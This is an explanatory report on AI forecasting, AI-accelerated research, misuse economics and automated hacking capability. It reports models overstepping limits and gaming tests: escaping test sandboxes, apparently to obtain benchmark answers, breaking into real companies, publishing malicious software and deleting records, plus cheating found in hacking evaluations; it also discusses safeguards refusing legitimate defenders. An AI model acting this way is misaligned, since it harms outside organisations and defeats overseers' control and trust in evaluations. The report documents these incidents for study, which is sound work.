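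The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and specialists in AI and other subjects. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts about AI's performance on three benchmarks and about whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the AI specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025.

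Four questions are a small sample, and the same surge in language models decided all of them, so the participants may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. But later panels seem to have made it too. A panel that the institute began in 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

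Forecasts of practical results, by contrast, were too high. Before METR published its first trial with programmers, it asked outside experts how much AI would help. The economists predicted that programmers would finish their tasks in 39% less time, and the machine-learning researchers predicted 38% less. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer. METR's next trial pointed to a modest speed-up, still well below the experts' predictions.

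### Extending a trend

Benchmark trends are easy to extend, but for years they were too short for long-range forecasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of speech recognition. A forecaster in 2013 could have estimated speech scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. New tests also saturate so fast that there are no benchmarks yet for systems a few years ahead. METR's time horizon solved this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's chart the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Witkin.

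The table extends several of METR's published trends to November 2026. The first starts from the one-hour horizon of March 2025, and the others start from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised suite.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon it implies for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025, original suite | 7 months | 7 hours |
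| Since 2019, revised suite | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR measured up to 27 hours. The original trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, and the steepest trend's was too high by a factor of more than three. The forecast depended mostly on how many years of data it used. METR (2026) warned in January that the trend was also "somewhat sensitive to task composition", and the 27-hour measurement comes from new tasks.

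The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, the time horizon grows at an accelerating rate, AI codes better than the best programmers by early 2027, and AI then does the research that leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) by the end of that year. The scenario expected agents to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score on the leaderboard that Stanford HAI consulted in February 2026 was 76.8%.

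In December 2025 the forecasters moved their predicted date for fully automated coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do the research alone. According to Naam, their more recent updates again project a takeoff fairly soon.

The scenario looks accurate by some measures and far off by others. In it, AI assistance doubles the pace at which the leading company improves its algorithms in late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. METR has estimated that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had doubled by October 2026. If better algorithms and more computing power had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and only the algorithms sped up, they would have had to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). That would put Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario, in line with the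 writer thezvi, who puts the lead at several months. By Naam's figures for OpenAI's agents, however, the scenario was far too fast.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on work?

In much of this record, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated economic effects. Tournament forecasters underestimated mathematics scores, while Hinton overestimated AI's effect on radiologists' jobs and experts overestimated how much it would help the programmers in METR's study.

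A likely cause is that people forecast benchmarks and jobs differently. They predicted benchmark scores by extending past progress, and hesitated to predict a jump. When they forecast effects on jobs, they considered what AI would be able to do but left out the cost of checking its work, the liability, and the parts of the job that AI could not do.

Several cases do not fit:

- *AI 2027* was too fast on SWE-bench Verified, and Steinhardt's forecasters were too fast on altered images.
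- The 2016 survey was too fast on laundry and about right on poker.
- Frey and Osborne thought application developers and writers were safe, and American payroll data now show fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to language models. Here an economic effect may have come sooner than the forecast suggested.
- AI companies' revenue has grown faster and faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark.

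The errors in the 2016 survey's forecasts fit a split between mental and physical tasks at least as well as a split between tests and work. Writing, coding and mathematics all came earlier than forecast, whether as tests or as practical skills, while folding clothes came later.

Errors in forecasts of test scores also show up sooner than errors in forecasts of economic effects. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to update the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by 30 countries, within a year of its first publication in January 2025. Over that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The three found the effects on society harder to evaluate, partly because people need time to fit AI into their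 work. A forecast of large economic effects that seems too fast in 2026 may therefore be only a few years early.

### Why a trend bends

Straight-line forecasts fail when the causes of progress change. The clearest example is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. A forecast that extended the trend from 2022 to early 2024 would have missed both accelerations.

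New methods often give a temporary boost. Developers at first used little computing power for the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, so they could multiply the amount several times over in a year. Once this training takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow no faster than the total. A company can also get a temporary boost by releasing an unusually large model, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd notes that the model costs about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests it is about five times larger. Such a model brings future gains forward, and the company cannot keep increasing model size at that rate.

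AI's contribution to research could speed up the trend for longer, because each better model would help build the next. This possibility accounts for most of the difference between moderate forecasts and those like *AI 2027*, and METR set out to measure this effect.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

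Most forecasters had expected less. thezvi reports that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Including unreleased models affected the result. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, based on fewer new models, was 1.7.

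METR judged that AI's help caused most of the acceleration, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

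The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. METR could not observe Anthropic without AI, so it inferred the share from interviews, surveys and internal records with several plausible interpretations. Members of its team disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders cannot determine the share from the redacted public version of the report.

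Karthik Tadepalli offers another explanation, which turns on the computing power used for experiments. Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and the tests need computers. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, including AI's, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *C* stays the same, labour has to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). A July note by METR (2026) used the same figure and guessed that Anthropic might get there "in the next year or so". Greenblatt had thought that a fourfold gain was very unlikely, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

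The pace also doubles if labour and computing power for experiments both double. In that case AI's help alone would raise the pace by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), less than half of the total gain. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that something like this happened, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computers for them. He puts AI's share below 50%. If Anthropic bought the computers only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could still credit AI with the whole gain. The distinction matters more for the future, because a speed-up that needs ever more computers will slow when the company can't get them.

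In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is needed to explain the change. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. METR partly agrees, saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

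The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its index should now climb in a straight line at the new rate, but if AI's help is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models. The newest, from November, was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but one strong model is consistent with either forecast.

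## Why do harmful uses follow from ordinary ones, and how fast do they spread?

Forecasts of AI progress usually concern useful work, but they are also relevant to harmful work, because much of it takes the same skills. Someone who can write a persuasive letter to a customer can write one to a fraud victim. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues based a general argument about misuse on this overlap. They considered only deliberate harm from AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

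*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, because some tasks that require intelligence are harmless and others are not. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. A drone that can find an address and drop off a parcel can also drop a bomb there. Developers who improve a component skill, such as finding flaws or navigating a city, therefore tend to improve harmful tasks along with ordinary ones, even if they don't intend to. Progress on a benchmark for that skill is a sign of progress on both, though how good a sign depends on what else the harmful task requires.

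Brundage and colleagues list six properties of AI that matter for security:

| Property | Meaning | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | The same system or knowledge serves harmless and harmful ends | Researchers may be unable to avoid helping attackers |
| Efficiency and scalability | A trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra computing power or copies repeat it many times | More people can afford an attack, and each can attack more often |
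| Performance beyond human level | Nothing in principle stops AI at the level of the best people | Some attacks become possible that no person could carry out, such as steering every drone in a swarm |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | The attacker need not meet or see the victim | People may be more willing to attack, and police find them less easily |
| Rapid diffusion | Software and findings are easier to copy than hardware | Limits on access are hard to maintain |
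| New weaknesses | AI fails in ways people don't, such as misreading a stop sign after someone alters a few pixels | Anyone who deploys AI gives attackers a new target |

They drew three predictions from these properties, assuming that nobody develops adequate defences. Existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out attacks, do so more often, and find more targets worth attacking. New threats would appear, such as software that imitates a particular person's voice, or tricks that exploit the AI systems other people use. Attacks would also change in character, becoming more effective, more closely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

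The condition makes the predictions hard to test. If some kind of attack stays rare, the argument may be wrong, or the defences may have worked.

### When a target becomes worth the attacker's time

The main example in the 2018 report is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a message tailored to one person, often posing as a friend or colleague, to get money or sensitive information. It works better than sending everyone the same email but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between effective attacks and large-scale ones.

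Suppose a message costs the attacker *c* and works with probability *p*. The attacker takes *V* from each victim and spends *F* on keeping up the deception and moving the money. The average profit per message is

*p*(*V* − *F*) − *c*,

which is positive only if *V* is more than *F* + *c*/*p*. The table uses invented figures, with *F* at $200.

| Method | Cost per message | Success rate | Smallest worthwhile *V* | Average profit when *V* is $500 |
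|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same email to everyone | $0.001 | 1 in 50,000 | $250 | $0.005 |
| Tailored by hand | $20 | 2% | $1,200 | −$14 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.20 | 2% | $210 | $5.80 |

It isn't worth an hour of an attacker's time to research and write a message to someone with $500 to lose, so that person gets only a generic email. Once AI writes the tailored message, the same person becomes a good target. Out of 10,000 such people, the generic email would probably catch nobody (0.2 victims on average), while the AI's messages would catch about 200. The need to check AI's output rules it out for a lot of ordinary work, but the attacker can skip checking because a bad message merely goes unanswered.

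After that first drop, cheaper AI makes little difference. If the cost of a message fell another 13-fold, as AI prices have done each year, the smallest worthwhile *V* would fall only from $210 to about $201. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the work that follows a victim's reply, so the threshold will drop much further only when AI does that work too. Moderate wariness would not protect people either, because the success rate would have to fall 30-fold, to below 0.07%, before a $500 victim stopped being profitable.

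### What else does an attacker need?

The example leaves out the risk of arrest. Suppose each successful fraud carries a 1% chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid. That adds $500 to *F* and raises the smallest worthwhile *V* to $710, so the $500 victims are again not worth attacking, although the messages still cost almost nothing. Policing can therefore matter more than the price of AI, and any anonymity that AI gives attackers could matter more than its efficiency. Other kinds of attack need materials, a laboratory or someone on the spot, which a better language model doesn't provide.

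Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyzed when published research helps attackers. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A finished tool extends the zone to people with little skill, and a trained model extends it to people who could never have paid for the training. Current AI models can also explain the steps and carry out some of them, which presumably widens the zone further.

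This is also why the relevant risk is what AI adds beyond existing tools. If 50 out of 1,000 would-be attackers could already succeed with a search engine and free software, and 60 could succeed with AI, the increase is ten people, however alarming the AI's answers look. Shevlane and Dafoe call the first group's position "counterfactual possession" because those people would have the knowledge anyway.

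A developer about to release a model can argue that it adds little because similar models are already available. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that reasoning and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, no single release looks important, but together they make attackers 63% more capable. But restraint by one organisation may achieve little. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version. Comparing a release with what is already available is the right way to estimate its effect, but a poor basis for a rule that every developer will follow.

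### Do the same skills help defenders as much?

A tool that is better at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on who gains more. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does, or how difficult it is.

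For attacks that exploit software flaws, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability *d*, independently. On average, the attacker is left with 100*a*(1 − *d*) usable flaws. If both sides use the same AI, *a* and *d* are equal, and as they rise together the number of usable flaws goes up and then down.

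| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the repairs | Usable flaws per user if 60% of users do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

The last column shows the weakness in the hopeful half of the result. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag in security, objects that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because they reveal where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which an open-weight model turned public Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. On the other hand, two copies of the same AI probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave fewer for the attacker than the model assumes.

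Software also favors defenders because its flaws are easier to fix than most other weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, that it removes the flaw completely, and that it can spread automatically over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV.

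AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are slow to change. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful most of the time. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but running it on ordinary calls would be expensive and intrusive, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also test their fakes against a detector and discard the ones it catches. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

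Biology may favour attackers more strongly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very good protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one, in which case having better AI doesn't help defenders much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, though a single study is thin evidence for such a broad claim.

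### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it releases the model's weights, so the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is roughly the time before a new capability becomes available without these controls.

Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones compare an open model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for hacking, as did CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index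 from Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Estimate by | Skill | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Best available | about 3 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
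| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |

All the named models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, according to Raschka.

The lags in the table differ partly because they were measured at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Makers of open models seem to train more for public tests, so the shorter lags in the table may be too short.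 Companies may also have had strong closed models for months before releasing them, so the gap between open models and the best model in any laboratory may be longer than all these figures.

For hacking, the lag behind closed models was probably longer on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short exercises, but on simulated attacks against a whole network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shrunk.

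Some advances may not spread on schedule, even when the lag is steady. AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, they had not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to build an attack on part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten tries. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but that index measures general ability, and the two models may differ in hacking ability.

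Once a model is available, its price limits how many people can use it. AISI calculated that hacking exercises both models solved every time cost $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released five months later. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use advertised prices, so the true cost of running the open models may differ. Some open models are also small enough to run on a personal computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

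### Restricted release

Companies with closed models can give different people different versions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that everyone could use Fable, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on some risky topics. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models for hacking.

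Safeguards of this kind inevitably block harmless requests. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, it stops 95 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the sessions it blocks are harmless. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

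Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November version, which keeps the two names. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Fable still refuses to write attack code or do most biology research. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The filter could be more accurate or more lenient, and we can't tell which from the number of blocks alone.

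Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse harmful requests, but people who run a model on their own machines can remove that training. CAISI makes this point even about GLM-5.2, which resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models did. Developers also cannot withdraw a model once it is published, so delaying publication is about the only control they have left. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That delay is short compared with a lag of four to seven months.

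The people closed models refuse are often defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Claude's safeguards mistook the company's investigation for an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not ban open weights. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that attackers adapt faster, and that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

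Both sides of this dispute are partly right, as the example of 100 flaws shows. Suppose vetted defenders have a strong closed model that finds 90% of the flaws, and attackers have an open one that finds 50%. If everyone installs the repairs, attackers are left with five usable flaws, compared with 25 if both sides had the open model. If only 60% of users install them, attackers have 23 usable flaws against the average user, compared with 35. Restricted release still helps, but organisations that are slow to install repairs, such as hospitals, benefit much less from the head start.

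## Has progress in coding made hacking automatable?

Companies restrict their strongest models on the assumption that a model that is good at programming will also be good at breaking into computers. This is reasonable because repairing a program and attacking it start with the same work. Suppose an online shop's software never checks that the quantity in an order is above zero, so someone can order minus two shirts and receive a refund. To fix this, a programmer has to read the code, notice the missing check, work out which orders cause trouble and add a line that rejects them. A thief can find the flaw by reading the code in the same way, then place one of those orders.

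A computer can also check both the repair and the attack by running them, so both suit the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Attack code is easier to write in one respect, because it only has to work, while maintainers often reject AI repairs that pass automated tests. But an intruder usually has to complete several steps without being noticed, on machines whose set-up they can't see.

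### Coding and hacking scores have risen together

The AI Security Institute tests models on both coding and hacking. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in 2023 and more than 40% in 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% to around 50%.

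Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" problems, where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. On OpenAI's set of these, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. Three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version built for programming, scored 76%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. AISI's expert-level tasks require up to ten years' experience, and no model completed one until 2025. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of them and Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%, The Decoder reports.

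In other tests, a model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. On one, ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express. Astra also did much better than Sol at ordinary command-line work.

These parallel gains fit the idea that coding skill carries over to hacking, but companies also train models directly on security work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to find flaws and test how attackers could use them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most hacking tasks. So general coding ability makes a model much better at hacking, and security training improves it further.

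Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives them the harder task of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges AI will solve next.

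Some successes may also be false. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and undetected cheating inflates scores.

### Time horizons for hacking

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, but focuses on the 80% success rate. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

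In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. It later revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved that figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's software tasks. At those rates, horizons grow about 5.9-fold a year for hacking and 7.2-fold for software. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, the two skills may well have been growing at the same pace.

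Then two models beat the trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have become about 45 minutes by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested that month, succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the suite, which would take an expert between eight and 12 hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has timed people on only some of them. But the suite has no longer tasks, so it cannot show at what length these models would start to fail.

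These results come from tests that limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable over time, but says that the limit makes the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

### Breaking into a simulated company

A real intrusion takes many steps, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through. The Last Ones (a 32-step attack on a company) and Cooling Tower each have a planted route to the goal and no active defence. Zero Energy, the newest range, has modern protections and no planted route. The table gives AISI's results, including one from a joint test with its American counterpart, CAISI, as described by TechInformed.

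| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
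| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with a security company's help, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models received a goal, administrator control of the fictional company's research systems, and no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they solved it by doing original security research, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

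A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so twelve successes in a row do not mean that the model never fails. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, but $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. Breaking into a network like this one is automatable at that price, since the AI needs no skilled person to guide it.

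The simulated network differed from real ones in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection software but nobody watching for intruders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI had planned, although they still had no login details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

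The NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards its result as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tools or a person steering the model might improve it.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models as High or Critical when they pass certain thresholds. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out in August 2026:

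- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rated Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The card says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". During testing, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes, gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

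The rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, which most customers do not get. Because of the rating, OpenAI must apply safeguards, including encrypted storage and monitoring of all the model's tool use, even when only its own staff use the model. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

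OpenAI wrote the threshold and decides whether its own models have passed it, and the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Outside tests broadly support the judgement on GPT-6 Astra. Results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. AISI placed it at the frontier for hacking, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The framework has no level above Critical, so it can no longer separate OpenAI's strongest models in this field, much as a saturated benchmark can't.

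### Break-ins during testing

Testers cannot lawfully let models break into other people's networks, but in 2026 this happened several times by accident. The July break-in at Hugging Face began when an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, apparently to get the solutions to the hacking benchmark it was taking, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

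All four began the same way. People gave a Claude model a capture-the-flag exercise without the usual safeguards and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody guided the attacks, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work by the model. Anthropic describes what happened:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.
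- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model got into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

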